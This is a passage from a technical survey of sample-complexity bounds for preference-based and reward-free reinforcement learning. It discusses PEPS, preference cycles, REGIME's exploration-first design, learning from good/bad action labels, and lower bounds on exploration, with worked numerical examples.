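Whether the reduction in steps justifies the extra comparisons depends on ε. At ε = 0.1, full-run PEPS needs four times as many comparisons as the early-stopping version and saves only a fifth of the steps, because both versions use the same 800 million steps for steering. At ε = 0.01, the early-stopping version needs 20 million comparisons and 208 billion steps, while the full-run version needs 80 million comparisons and 8.4 billion steps, which is still four times as many comparisons but reduces the steps by a factor of 25.

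Taken at face value, the bounds at ε = 0.1 imply that each additional comparison saves about 65 episodes. At the speeds assumed earlier for the lock, 65 episodes take less than a tenth of a second in the fast simulation and about half an hour on the physical robot. A comparison takes a person ten seconds, so making more of them saves time on the robot but not in the simulation.

However, Xu and colleagues' proof does not guarantee the figure of 800,000 comparisons for full-run PEPS. The algorithm collects a comparison after every second arrival, including during the burn-in, and the proof limits the comparisons only by the total number of episodes, which is about 161 million in the example. Their stated bound is lower because it keeps only the part that dominates when ε is very small. A two-phase variant in their appendix does meet the bound of 800,000 comparisons, with a few million additional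 steps. It first learns to reach every state without comparisons, then estimates how reachable each state is, and only then starts the duels.

### When the better policy loses the duel

Both methods rely on the better policy winning most of its duels. Xu and colleagues assume that there is a constant C₀ > 0 such that, for any two policies π and π′ and any state from which π has the higher expected reward,

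P(a trajectory of π beats one of π′) − 1/2 ≥ C₀ × (difference in expected reward).

The best policy then beats every other policy more than half the time, making it a Condorcet winner in dueling-bandit terms. The assumption is stronger than it looks, because people see one trajectory from each policy rather than the average.

Suppose that a judge always picks the trajectory with the higher reward. Xu and colleagues give an example with three policies:

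- Policy A earns 1 with probability 20% and 0.01 otherwise, for an average of 0.208.
- Policy B always earns 0.02.
- Policy C earns 0.5 with probability 60% and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.3.

B beats A in 80% of duels, because A usually earns 0.01. C beats B in 60%. But A beats C in 52%, since A wins whenever it earns 1 or C earns nothing. The preferences form a cycle, and C loses to A even though C is the best policy. A reviewer of Xu and colleagues' paper compared the effect to nontransitive dice, a set in which each die tends to beat the next and the last tends to beat the first.

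A judge who makes mistakes breaks the circle. The last column below applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the same rewards.

| Duel | Wins with a perfectly consistent judge | Wins with a noisy judge |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 20% | 54% |
| C against B | 60% | 57% |
| C against A | 48% | 52% |

With the noisy judge, the order of the policies matches their average rewards. A narrow loss counts for less than a large win because the judge is often wrong about close cases and rarely about clear ones. A consistent judge gives a loss by 0.01 the same weight as a win by 0.98.

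Asking a consistent judge more questions does not help. If C's better outcome were worth 0.05 instead of 0.5, the outcomes would still have the same order and the judge would give the same answers, but C's average would drop to 0.03 and A would be the best policy. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that answers which depend only on the sign of the reward difference can leave the optimal policy undetermined.

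Xu and colleagues prove that their assumption holds in two cases. In the first, the chance of preferring a trajectory rises in proportion to the reward difference. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) relies on this condition for an earlier method, DPS. In the second, the environment is deterministic, so each policy has only one trajectory from a given state, and the judge prefers the better trajectory with a fixed probability above one half. The assumption therefore holds on the ten-step lock when the judge is perfectly consistent.

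The dueling algorithms add their own requirements. Early-stopping PEPS reaches its bound with an algorithm that requires strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if x is better than y and y is better than z, x must beat z by a margin at least as large as each of the other two. Full-run PEPS uses an algorithm that also requires the margin between x and z to be no larger than the sum of the other two. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which human preferences were not even transitive.

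The reviewers doubted that real people satisfy these conditions. The meta-review of Xu and colleagues' paper recommended acceptance but questioned using trajectory comparisons as votes between policies, since the usual reason for asking people to compare trajectories is to learn about the reward. The example supports this objection, because a learner that fits a reward can estimate from rollouts how often A earns 1, and needs people only to judge how much that outcome is worth. PEPS has to learn both from the duels, but it does not depend on hand-written features or on an exact formula for how people answer.

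### Tests in small environments

Xu and colleagues tested PEPS with simulated judges in two kinds of environment. In the first, the learner crosses a 4 × 4 grid from the top left to the bottom right, moving right or down at each step. Three random squares carry a reward of 1/3, and the best route collects two of them. The other environments have 20 states over five steps, with random rewards and transitions. They compared PEPS with DPS and with EPMC, an older method that uses preferences to estimate how good each action is in each state.

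With a nearly consistent judge, PEPS almost always found the best route through the grid. With a much noisier judge, who preferred a route with one more reward only about 58% of the time, the results of all three methods varied widely. When the researchers lowered this figure to 50.3%, PEPS did no better than the others on the grid. In the random environments, PEPS did best under every judge they tried, and in the main tests its lead was larger than two standard deviations. Xu and colleagues attribute this to DPS and EPMC exploring almost at random in practice, since both need good estimates of the actions' values before they can explore well.

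The tested version of PEPS differed from the one in the proofs. It used Q-learning instead of EULER to save computing time, and it held duels in whatever state it reached, whether or not that was the target. The researchers also tuned the settings of PEPS but left those of DPS and EPMC at their defaults, which may explain part of PEPS's lead. The budgets ran from two to eight episodes per non-terminal state, which came to at most 160 episodes in the random environments. For an environment of that size with four actions, the full-run bound at ε = 0.1 is about 160 million episodes, so PEPS can evidently be useful with far fewer episodes than its guarantee requires.

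Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, built an environment in which comparing single trajectories usually favors the worse action. One action always earns 1. The other earns 10 a tenth of the time and slightly less than 1 otherwise, so it averages close to 1.9, yet a consistent judge prefers the first action in nine duels out of ten. They therefore asked the judge to compare two batches of trajectories by their average reward. The better action wins whenever its batch contains at least one 10, which happens 19% of the time with two trajectories, 34% with four and 52% with seven. In their tests, batches of two and four led to the wrong policy and larger batches led to the right one. Beyond a certain size, larger batches only used more episodes.

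The BSAD algorithm also works backwards through duels, but moves to the previous step as soon as every state has a clear winner. It did better than a batched version of PEPS, however many exploration episodes PEPS received. Unlike PEPS, BSAD aims for the exactly optimal action in every state, so it cannot be less accurate in the rarely reached ones. Its bound on the number of episodes grows with the inverse square of the probability of reaching a state, so making the rarest state ten times less likely to be reached can multiply the bound by a hundred.

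## Exploring first and asking afterwards

PEPS collects comparisons while it is still learning to reach states, so people have to be available for as long as it explores. Its two-phase variant showed that exploration can come before the comparisons. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) builds a complete method, REGIME, around this order. The system first gathers every trajectory it will show, people then answer all the questions in one batch, and the remaining steps need only computation.

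The reasons for exploring first are partly practical. When a method alternates between rollouts and questions, people have to wait while the system collects the next pair of trajectories. If the questions come after exploration, they can go to many people at once in a batch, and nobody has to wait while engineers tune the rest of the method. The order also changes how many comparisons are needed in theory.

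REGIME can access the environment only through rollouts. Unlike PEPS, it fits a reward, so it assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

### From a model to a list of questions

REGIME begins with reward-free exploration, which gathers enough data to plan for every possible reward before any reward is known. It uses this data to estimate the probability of each next state. For any policy, the error in these probabilities must be at most ε′ on average over the states that the policy visits, so a state that no policy reaches often can have a large error. On the ten-step lock, this stage finds all ten actions that open the lock and stores them in the model, although the learner doesn't yet know whether people prefer the lock open.

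The learner then chooses its questions inside the model. For any policy π, the model gives the expected features φ̂(π), the average of φ(τ) over the trajectories that π would produce. REGIME keeps a design matrix V, which starts at λI, and looks for the two policies π and π′ with the highest score

√(x̂ᵀV⁻¹x̂), where x̂ = φ̂(π) − φ̂(π′).

Because of the inverse of V, a difference counts for less if earlier pairs have already covered its direction. REGIME adds x̂x̂ᵀ to V and searches for the next pair, repeating this until it has N pairs. The search uses no answers and no new trajectories, so REGIME chooses all the policy pairs before it runs any of them.

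Suppose a robot has only three policies. Policy B is 2 units faster than policy A, and policy C keeps 1 more unit of clearance than A. With λ = 1, the squared scores change as follows.

| Pair | Difference in speed and clearance | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | (2, −1) | 5 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| B against A | (2, 0) | 4 | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| C against A | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

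REGIME picks the pair B and C in the first round because these policies differ most. That choice also covers much of the difference between A and B, but the pair A and B still has the highest score in the second round. By the third round the three scores are close, and the pair that started with the lowest score ties for the highest.

Once the list is complete, the robot runs both policies in each pair once. As in the duels of PEPS, a single rollout can differ from the policy's average, but these deviations largely cancel out over many pairs, and the proof bounds the remainder.

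People then compare the N pairs of trajectories, and REGIME fits the weights by maximum likelihood. It returns the policy with the highest predicted reward in the model. Zhan and colleagues note that any efficient reinforcement learning algorithm could do this last step instead. An algorithm that learns in the real environment would require more interactions with it.

### How many answers are enough

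The comparison count follows from a short argument, which is easiest to see when the model is exact. Write π* for the best policy, π̂ for the policy that REGIME returns, θ for the true weights and θ̂ for the fitted ones. Under the fitted weights π̂ looks at least as good as π*, so the reward it really loses is at most (θ − θ̂)·x, where x = φ(π*) − φ(π̂). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality splits this into two factors:

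loss ≤ √(xᵀV⁻¹x) × √((θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂)).

The coverage factor, on the left, is the score of the pair π* and π̂. REGIME cannot identify this pair, but it could have chosen it in any round and always chose the pair with the highest score. Since scores never rise as V grows, the final score of this pair cannot exceed the average score of the chosen pairs. That average falls roughly as √(d/N), because every choice lowers the scores of similar pairs.

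The fitting factor, on the right, is about κ√d by the bound of Zhu and colleagues. The loss is therefore at most about κd/√N, which reaches ε when

N = κ²d²/ε².

Neither S nor A appears in this formula. Using the tighter bound of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues in the same argument would presumably reduce the number of comparisons to κd²/ε².

An inexact model adds errors to the expected features of all N pairs. Their combined effect stays below ε only if the model's error ε′ shrinks in proportion to ε/√d, so a reward with more features requires a more accurate model.

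### The price of an unknown environment

Zhan and colleagues compare REGIME with an earlier method from *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021). In each round, that method runs two policies, and a person compares the resulting trajectories. It selects the two policies by keeping only those that could still be the best, given the answers so far, and choosing the pair whose features differ most in uncertain directions. If the environment is unknown, it also adds a bonus for policies that visit poorly known states and actions.

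Pacchiano and colleagues bound the regret, which is the reward lost during learning compared with always using the best policy. When the transition probabilities are known, their bound grows as κd√T over T rounds and does not depend on S or A. When they are unknown, the bound has additional terms. Ignoring factors that depend on H, the largest of these is S√(AdT).

If the total regret over T rounds is at most C√T, the average loss per round is at most C/√T, which falls to ε after C²/ε² rounds. Zhan and colleagues use this to convert regret bounds into the following counts for an ε-optimal policy.

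| Method | Trajectory pairs | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² |
| REGIME | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | κ²d²/ε² |

The term S²Ad comes from having to explore an unknown environment. Reward-free exploration takes on the order of S²A/ε′² episodes, and ε′ must shrink with ε/√d, which contributes the factor d. Lower bounds show that the S² is unavoidable if the data must work for every possible reward. The term appears in the number of trajectories both methods need. In the earlier method it also appears in the number of comparisons, because every round requires a comparison from a person, even when the pair of trajectories was chosen mainly to learn about the environment.

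With S = 100 states, A = 10 actions, d = 10 features and a total reward of at most 1, κ is about 5.1. Then S²Ad is 1,000,000 and κ²d² is about 2,600, so REGIME collects about 390 trajectory pairs for every comparison. The value 5.1 follows from the paper's definition of κ, but the paper also writes out a formula for κ with doubled exponents, which would give 9.5 and a ratio near 110. These figures leave out constants, logarithms, and the factors in H and in the sizes of the features and weights.

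At the speeds assumed earlier for the lock, 390 pairs, or 780 rollouts, take less than a second in the fast simulation. The physical robot needs six and a half hours to run them in preparation for a question that a person answers in ten seconds. Exploring before asking, as REGIME does, therefore suits a simulator, or a robot whose environment is much smaller than the lock.

The ratio depends heavily on the range of the reward, because κ grows exponentially with it. The next table is for the same environment with ε = 0.1.

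| Largest total reward | κ | Comparisons | Trajectory pairs | Pairs per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 260,000 | 100 million | 390 |
| 3 | 22 | 4.9 million | 105 million | 21 |
| 5 | 150 | 226 million | 326 million | 1.4 |

With a total reward of up to 5, the answers are so predictable in the worst case that comparisons dominate both counts, and exploration adds less than half to the number of pairs. REGIME can do little to avoid this. It searches for large differences in features while the reward is still unknown, so it cannot search for pairs that are also close in reward.

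Zhan and colleagues offer a variant in which people compare two actions in the same state instead of two whole trajectories. κ then depends on how much reward a single action can lose. If the total reward can reach 10 but no single mistake loses more than 1, κ drops from about 22,000 to 5.1. But people must judge each action by assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards, and they may not know what that behaviour is.

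The saving also depends on having few features. If every combination of state and action has its own reward, d equals SA, or 1,000 in the example. The bound on comparisons is then ten thousand times higher, and the ratio falls from 390 to about 5.

Exploration takes fewer rollouts per question when several people want different things from the same system. The same trajectories work for any reward that is linear in the chosen features, so a second person can answer the same questions without new rollouts. With ten people, the ratio in the example falls from 390 to 39. The word "reward-agnostic" in the paper's title fits this use, because the pairs only need to work for linear rewards of this kind. The underlying model meets a stricter standard, since reward-free exploration prepares it for any reward.

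None of this proves that mixing exploration with questions requires more questions. The table compares two upper bounds, and Pacchiano and colleagues leave the minimum number of comparisons needed to future work. A method like theirs might skip the question in rounds that serve only to explore. When the two are mixed, early answers can also rule out bad policies, an advantage the bounds do not show. REGIME, by contrast, uses comparisons on directions that may matter only for behaviour nobody wants. *UBP2* differs from REGIME in starting with no interaction collected in advance, and describes this as a more realistic test of how few answers a method needs.

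### Environments with too many states to count

A bound that grows with S² is of little use for a robot with a camera, where almost every image is a new state. Zhan and colleagues therefore extend REGIME to linear Markov decision processes, in which the features that determine the reward also determine where each action leads:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ(s′).

The learner knows φ but not μ. The d features of a state and action contain everything about them that affects what happens next, however many states there are.

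In this setting the learner estimates the expected features of policies directly, without building a full model of the environment. REGIME used its model only to compute these features. To estimate the expected value of the third feature at step 5, for instance, the learner defines a reward equal to that feature at step 5 and zero at every other step. A policy's expected total reward then equals the feature's expected value at step 5, and standard methods can estimate it from recorded episodes. The learner uses the same recordings for every feature, step and policy.

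To collect those recordings, the learner follows an exploration algorithm whose only reward is a bonus for going where the data are still thin. The full method needs

(d⁵ + κ²d²)/ε² trajectory pairs and κ²d²/ε² comparisons.

Neither count now depends on the number of states, S. Zhan and colleagues describe this as the first such guarantee for learning from preferences in linear Markov decision processes. With d = 10 and κ = 5.1, the learner collects about 40 trajectory pairs per comparison, whether the environment has a hundred states or a billion. This ratio depends instead on the feature dimension d and rises steeply with it, reaching about 4,800 at d = 50.

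The simplified formulas omit factors that matter here. In the detailed bounds, exploration grows with H⁹ and the number of comparisons with H⁵, so episodes of ten steps would multiply the ratio of exploration to comparisons by another 10,000. The assumption is also strong, since somebody has to supply features that predict every transition exactly.

The learner must also estimate the expected features of every policy it might choose, and it needs more data when these policies are more varied. Zhan and colleagues restrict the choice to policies that turn a weighted sum of the features into action probabilities. They prove that this class contains a policy within ε of the best one.

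### The search for the best pair

REGIME's guarantee assumes that it finds the highest-scoring pair of policies in every round. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues object that this step is computationally intractable even when there are few states and the learner knows all the transition probabilities. They make the same objection to Pacchiano and colleagues' method. They cite *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020), where the problem arises in a setting in which the learner sees a numeric score for each trajectory.

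Trying every policy is infeasible, because even 20 states and 4 actions give 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, deterministic policies, and about 6 × 10^23 pairs of them. Ordinary planning involves the same number of policies, but dynamic programming easily finds the best one by working backwards from the last step, as PPS does. This works because the total reward is a sum over steps, so the best last action in a state does not depend on how the learner got there.

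The score depends on the whole trajectory and can't be split into a sum over steps. Suppose a policy can either raise a feature by 1 or lower it by 1.5 at each of two steps, and the policy it is compared with leaves the feature at 0. Raising it twice gives a distance of 2, lowering it twice gives 3, and doing one of each gives 0.5. The better action at the second step depends on the first action, even though both first actions lead to the same state, so dynamic programming fails. A search that starts from raising twice and changes one action at a time also fails, because changing either action cuts the distance from 2 to 0.5.

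The learner has to maximise a convex function over a convex set. Efroni and colleagues point out that such problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They do not prove that the cases produced by policies are hard.

The amount of computation also depends on the number of features. For any fixed set of weights, ordinary planning can find the policies with the highest and lowest weighted sums of features, which are the two farthest apart in that direction. The learner could therefore solve the problem by trying enough directions. With two weights to learn, steps of one degree need 180 directions and 360 rounds of planning, which a computer can manage. An equally fine grid for ten weights has roughly 10^17 directions. REGIME also allows separate weights for each step of the episode, so two features over five steps make ten weights.

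Zhan and colleagues suggest representing the two policies with neural networks and using gradient ascent to raise the score. Each step amounts to treating V⁻¹x̂ as a set of reward weights and updating one policy to increase that reward and the other to decrease it, so standard policy-gradient methods apply. The optimization runs inside the learned model and requires no interaction with the environment.

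Gradient ascent can, however, stop at a local peak, as in the two-step example and perhaps in Bıyık and Sadigh's solver. REGIME could still work with a moderately bad search. If every chosen pair reached at least half of the highest possible score, the coverage factor would at most double, and four times as many comparisons would make up for it. But gradient ascent does not guarantee any fraction of the maximum. Randomised methods, such as those of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues and of *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023), avoid the search by drawing reward weights at random.

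### Good or bad instead of better or worse

The search is also much easier if the learner picks its questions from a finite list. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023), the learner explores first and then asks people only about states and actions it has visited. For each question, a person labels one action in one state as good or bad, so the labels are absolute judgements rather than comparisons.

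In the exploration phase, the learner's only reward is a bonus that shrinks as it visits a state and action more often. Kong and Yang call this phase reward-free, although their guarantee covers a given list of tasks rather than every possible reward at once. Making the list longer adds only logarithmic factors to the number of episodes.

The recorded episodes supply a pool of state–action pairs for each step. For each pair, the learner measures how much two response models could disagree about it while still agreeing closely on the pairs already chosen. It adds the pair with the largest possible disagreement and repeats. With a linear model, this measure is essentially REGIME's score, applied to the features of one state and action instead of the difference between two policies, and the learner can compute it for every pair in the pool. As in REGIME, the choice doesn't depend on the answers,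 so people receive all the questions in one batch.

Kong and Yang assume that every action is either good, with reward 1, or bad, with reward 0. People make mistakes, but they call a good action good with probability above 1/2 + Δ and a bad action good with probability below 1/2 − Δ, where Δ is the noise margin. If people are right at least 80% of the time, Δ is 0.3.

Because of this margin, the number of labels does not grow as ε shrinks. The learner estimates the probability that a person would call each action good, and treats the action as good if the estimate exceeds 1/2. Suppose Δ is 0.05 and the true probability for some action is 0.56. Any estimate between 0.51 and 0.61 gives the correct reward of 1, so a more precise estimate would not change the result. Once all the estimates are within Δ of the truth, the learner knows the reward of every entry in the pool exactly.

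With d features, this takes about Hd²/Δ² labels, whatever the value of ε. The number of episodes still depends on ε. For a finite number of states, the bound is

H⁴SA/ε² + H³S²A/ε.

Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the first term by 100 and the second by 10, but adds no labels. In REGIME the same change multiplies the number of comparisons by 100, because the weights can take any value and a better policy requires more precise weights.

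The independence from ε comes from the assumption that rewards take only two values, with a clear gap between people's responses to them. It doesn't come from exploring before collecting feedback, since REGIME does that too. Kong and Yang extend the result to rewards with several evenly spaced levels. Comparisons between trajectories generally have no such gap, because people's answers split almost evenly when two trajectories are nearly equal.

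The margin has to hold for every state and action, including borderline ones. If people call even one action good only 51% of the time, Δ can be at most 0.01, where the bound requires 900 times as many labels as at 0.3. Kong and Yang argue that a person who answers almost at random could not be expected to help anyway, but they also discuss a weaker condition on the noise for someone who judges most actions very well and is undecided about a few.

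They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states, two steps per episode and five features, and averaged the results over 100 trials. The learner had ten actions at the first step and three at the second. With Δ = 0.05, it needed about 70 labels to find a policy within 0.02 of the best, while a version that chose questions at random from the same pool needed about 200. Both versions explored in the same way, so the difference came entirely from the choice of questions.

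The learner needed about 150 labels to find a policy within 0.01 of the best, compared with 2,000 environment steps. The formula Hd²/Δ² gives 20,000 labels for these settings even without its constants, so the method did far better than its guarantee. The learner needed more labels for a smaller error (150 rather than 70), which is consistent with the guarantee. The bound describes the point where every reward in the pool is right, and before then each additional label can still correct some of them.

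The margin made a large difference in practice too. With 100 labels, the average error was 0.05 at Δ = 0.02, 0.02 at Δ = 0.05 and 0.005 at Δ = 0.1.

The figure of 2,000 steps is less informative about how much exploration is needed. Kong and Yang fixed it in advance for all the tests, so it is not the smallest number that would have worked. The environment was also easy to explore. The fixed starting state had ten actions, and there were at most 20 later states with three actions each. That makes at most 70 pairs of state and action, and a learner acting at random would soon have tried most of them.

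## How much exploration is unavoidable

The bounds for PEPS and REGIME show how much exploration is enough for those two methods, but a better method might need less. A lower bound is proved by finding an environment so hard to learn that no algorithm can succeed there with fewer episodes than the bound.

Most of this work assumes a numeric reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so an episode of H steps can earn at most H. Unlike Xu and colleagues, it counts each state only once in S, even though an action's effect in that state may change from step to step.

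### Preparing for every reward

REGIME's first stage, reward-free exploration, comes from *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020). The learner first runs K episodes without seeing any rewards. It then receives a reward function and must compute an ε-optimal policy from the recorded episodes, without further interaction. The same recordings must work for any number of reward functions, including ones that an adversary designs after looking at them. The paper proposed this setting because engineers often adjust a reward by trial and error, and an ordinary algorithm would have to collect new trajectories after every adjustment.

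For each state and step, the algorithm learns policies that reach that state at that step, much as PEPS does. It then collects data by running policies picked at random from among them. Like PEPS, it ignores the states that are hardest to reach, in this case those that no policy reaches with probability above ε/(2SH²). In all other states, it tries each action at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as any policy could.

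Jin and colleagues also proved that every algorithm with this guarantee needs on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes. If the learner knows the reward in advance, SAH²/ε² are enough. Preparing for every reward therefore takes S times as many episodes.

### An environment with 800 unknown distributions

The factor of S comes from a small example problem. In one state the learner has A actions, and each leads at random to one of 2n final states, where the learner stays until the episode ends. Every action reaches all the final states with almost equal probability, and the learner has to find the slight differences.

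If the learner knows which final states give a reward, it only needs to estimate how often each action leads to one of them. If the reward is chosen later and could be anything, the learner needs to estimate each action's whole distribution over final states. With 32 final states and 10,000 tries of one action, the measured frequency of a group of 16 states fixed in advance is typically within half a percentage point of the truth. But an adversary can place the reward on exactly the states that came up too often by chance. Their combined measured frequency is about 2.2 percentage points too high, and reducing that error to half a point takes roughly 20 times as many tries. This multiple grows in proportion to the number of final states.

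Jin and colleagues placed n such puzzles at the ends of a branching path. The learner knows how to reach each puzzle, and a reward of 1 at any of them can force it to go there, so it must solve them all. A final state gives its reward again at every remaining step, so an error in the probability of reaching that state counts up to H times, which gives the bound its H² factor.

Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, made the puzzles depend on time. Their learner can wait at the start before it sets off, and each puzzle has different probabilities at different steps. A reward for leaving at one particular step makes any other departure costly, so the learner has to solve every puzzle for each of H/4 departure times. This raises the lower bound to

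S²AH³/ε² episodes.

An algorithm from 2021 already achieves this number up to logarithmic factors, so nobody can improve on it by much.

With S = 100, A = 10 and H = 20, the construction has 16 puzzles, 5 departure times and 10 actions, so there are 800 unknown distributions over 32 final states. Each episode yields one draw from one of these distributions. The learner spends its other steps waiting, moving to the puzzle or staying in a final state.

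Ridel and Cohen define sample complexity as a number of episodes, though they sometimes write of "samples". At ε = 0.1, the formula gives 80 billion episodes, or 1.6 trillion steps. It leaves out a constant, so these figures indicate only the scale. An ε of 0.1 is also a strict accuracy target, since it is half a percent of the largest possible total reward.

### When only some rewards matter

The adversary can exploit chance errors only because it may choose any reward. Reward-agnostic exploration restricts the choice to a fixed class, whose size is at most polynomial in S, A and H and which does not depend on the data. For this problem, Ridel and Cohen prove an upper bound of

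SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε episodes.

The terms correspond to two stages of the algorithm. In the steering stage, which accounts for S²AH⁴/ε, the learner learns how to reach every place. It gives itself a reward of 1/(c + N) for each combination of place, action and step, where N counts the earlier visits, so it favors combinations it has rarely visited. The constant c is about SH², and the learner can ignore combinations that it reaches with a probability below about ε/(SAH²). Visiting a combination that rare SH² times takes S²AH⁴/ε episodes. In the data stage, the learner runs the finished exploration policy SAH³/ε² times to estimate the transition probabilities.

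The table gives the number of episodes for the same example.

| ε | Every reward | Limited class, data | Limited class, steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 billion | 0.8 billion | 160 billion |
| 0.01 | 8 trillion | 80 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| 0.0005 | 3,200 trillion | 32 trillion | 32 trillion |

Steering takes SHε times as many episodes as data collection, so it needs more episodes unless ε is below 1/(SH), which is 0.0005 here. At ε = 0.1, steering takes so many episodes that the guarantee for a limited class of rewards is worse than the guarantee for every reward. Restricting the class lowers the bound only when ε is below about 1/H, or 0.05.

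The steering term appears only in an upper bound, so a better algorithm might avoid most of the steering. Ridel and Cohen had already reduced the term from S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε in earlier work, which would be 4 billion times as large in this example. Chen and Zhang remove it for a learner that has the list of M rewards before it explores. Their algorithm needs SAH³ log M/ε² episodes for any ε. It is still unknown whether the term can also be removed when the rewards stay hidden during exploration.

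In each episode, Chen and Zhang's learner picks a reward at random from the list of M rewards and follows the policy that looks best for it under optimistic estimates. It later replays these policies to obtain cautious estimates from fresh data. The learner becomes more likely to pick a reward if the gap between that reward's optimistic and cautious estimates is wide. Chen and Zhang also prove a lower bound in which log M is replaced by the smaller of log M and S. Once the list is exponentially long in S, the learner gains little by preparing only for the rewards on the list instead of for every possible reward.

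They tested the algorithm in random environments with ten places, five actions and six steps. It needed about 1,240 episodes for 4 rewards and 3,153 for 128 to bring the largest error on any reward down to 0.1. The formula, even without its constant, gives 1.5 million episodes for 4 rewards. These environments were far easier than the worst case because every action could lead to every place. With 16 rewards, Jin and colleagues' reward-free algorithm had a smaller error than this one at two of the nine numbers of episodes tried.

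### The missing reward and the missing simulator

Bounds for simulators show that the factor of S arises because the reward is missing, not because PEPS and REGIME work without a simulator. These bounds count single simulator queries, so a comparison requires multiplying the number of episodes by H.

*Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) analyses a simple way to use a simulator. The learner tries every action in every state at every step equally often, estimates the transition probabilities and plans in the resulting model. For one known reward, this takes SAH⁴/ε² queries, and the bound again holds for every ε. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' bound for rollout-only access is SAH³/ε² episodes, which is the same number of steps because each episode has H steps.

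| What the learner prepares for | Simulator queries | Rollout steps |
|---|---|---|
| One known reward | SAH⁴/ε² = 16 billion | SAH⁴/ε² = 16 billion |
| Every reward | 80 billion to 1.6 trillion | S²AH⁴/ε² = 1.6 trillion |

The range in the bottom row follows from two observations. Learning the 800 distributions still takes S²AH³/ε² draws with a simulator, and a simulator can always imitate rollouts.

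A simulator would save 19 of every 20 steps in that environment because it can skip the waiting and walking. Other environments don't allow this shortcut. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models* (Wang, 2026) uses one for a lower bound in which each action has only a 1/H chance of moving the learner out of its current state, and only an exit reveals anything useful. The simulator can put the learner in the right state, but it still takes H queries on average to see one exit.

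Wang's results also narrow the range in the table. They concern endless episodes in which each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, and H is 1/(1 − γ). The transition probabilities do not change over time, so the powers of H are not comparable with those above, but the powers of S are. Preparing for one known reward takes SAH³/ε² samples in this setting, and *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) determines this number up to a constant factor, including its dependence on log(SA). Wang proves that S²AH³/ε² simulator queries are enough to prepare for every reward.

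The matching lower bound uses one reward for each possible group of final states. Finding good policies for all these rewards in effect requires identifying every distribution, which takes S times as many queries as finding a good policy for one reward, even if the learner chooses each query based on earlier results. A learner prepared for every reward must also have good policies for these rewards, so the factor of S remains even with a simulator.

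In the worst case, not knowing the reward multiplies the required exploration by S, with or without a simulator. For one known reward, lacking a simulator does not change the order of the worst-case bound. Individual environments can differ greatly from the worst case. A simulator helps most when states are hard to reach, because the learner can sample from them without having to navigate there.

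### A reward with d weights

Learning from comparisons rarely requires considering every possible reward function. Rewards that are weighted sums of d features form a much smaller class, though still an infinite one.

A finite list of weights can stand in for all the possible weights. Suppose that each feature lies between −1 and 1 and that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. If the weights change by 0.00125 in total, the reward of each step changes by at most 0.00125, and the total reward over 20 steps changes by at most 0.025. So if the list has an entry within 0.00125 of any possible weights, a policy within 0.05 of the best for the entry nearest the true weights is within 0.1 of the best for the true weights. With d = 10, such a list needs at most about 10³² entries, the natural logarithm of which is 74. In general, the logarithm grows roughly as d log(H/ε) and does not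 depend on S.

Putting this into Chen and Zhang's bound replaces the factor S with 74. With 100 places, that saves almost nothing, and the stricter accuracy of 0.05 cancels the saving. With 10,000 places, the saving would be large. The calculation counts only episodes, not computation, and no computer could run an algorithm that keeps track of 10³² rewards.

Wang avoids the long list by treating weighted averages directly. A good policy for each reward is not enough to cover their averages. Suppose that under two rewards, one action earns 1 and 0, another earns 0 and 1, and a third earns 0.6 and 0.6. The third action is best when both rewards count equally, although it is best for neither alone. Wang proves that one dataset of about SAH³ log(em)/ε² queries is enough for every weighted average of m known rewards, as long as log(em) is below S. The proof works because similar weights lead to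 similar values, so they can share most of the data.

This result applies to the linear class above. The d features and their negatives, each shifted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, give 2d known rewards. Every reward in the class is a weighted average of these, up to the same shift and scale. With ten features, m is 20 and log(em) is about 4. For rollout-only access, Wang's survey of earlier bounds lists one that grows with m itself instead of its logarithm.

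| What the data must serve | Exploration compared with one known reward |
|---|---|
| Every reward, S = 100 | 100 times |
| Linear rewards, through a list | 74 times |
| Linear rewards, rollout-only | 20 times |
| Linear rewards, simulator | 4 times |

These multiples leave out constants and other logarithms. They also assume that the learner receives the exact weights after exploring, so applying them to preferences is an inference rather than a theorem. If the learner explores for the whole linear class and asks its questions afterwards, as REGIME does, the data would already contain what it needs to plan for the fitted reward, and any remaining error would come from asking too few questions.

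The results for lists and weighted averages have not yet been proven to carry over to REGIME, which chooses its questions by predicting the features of any policy it might run. They guarantee a good policy for each reward, but REGIME needs accurate predictions for every policy, and this stronger requirement might bring back the factor of S. A learner could perhaps avoid it by comparing only policies that are each best for some weights, as Katz and colleagues did with cars.

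### More states than anyone can list

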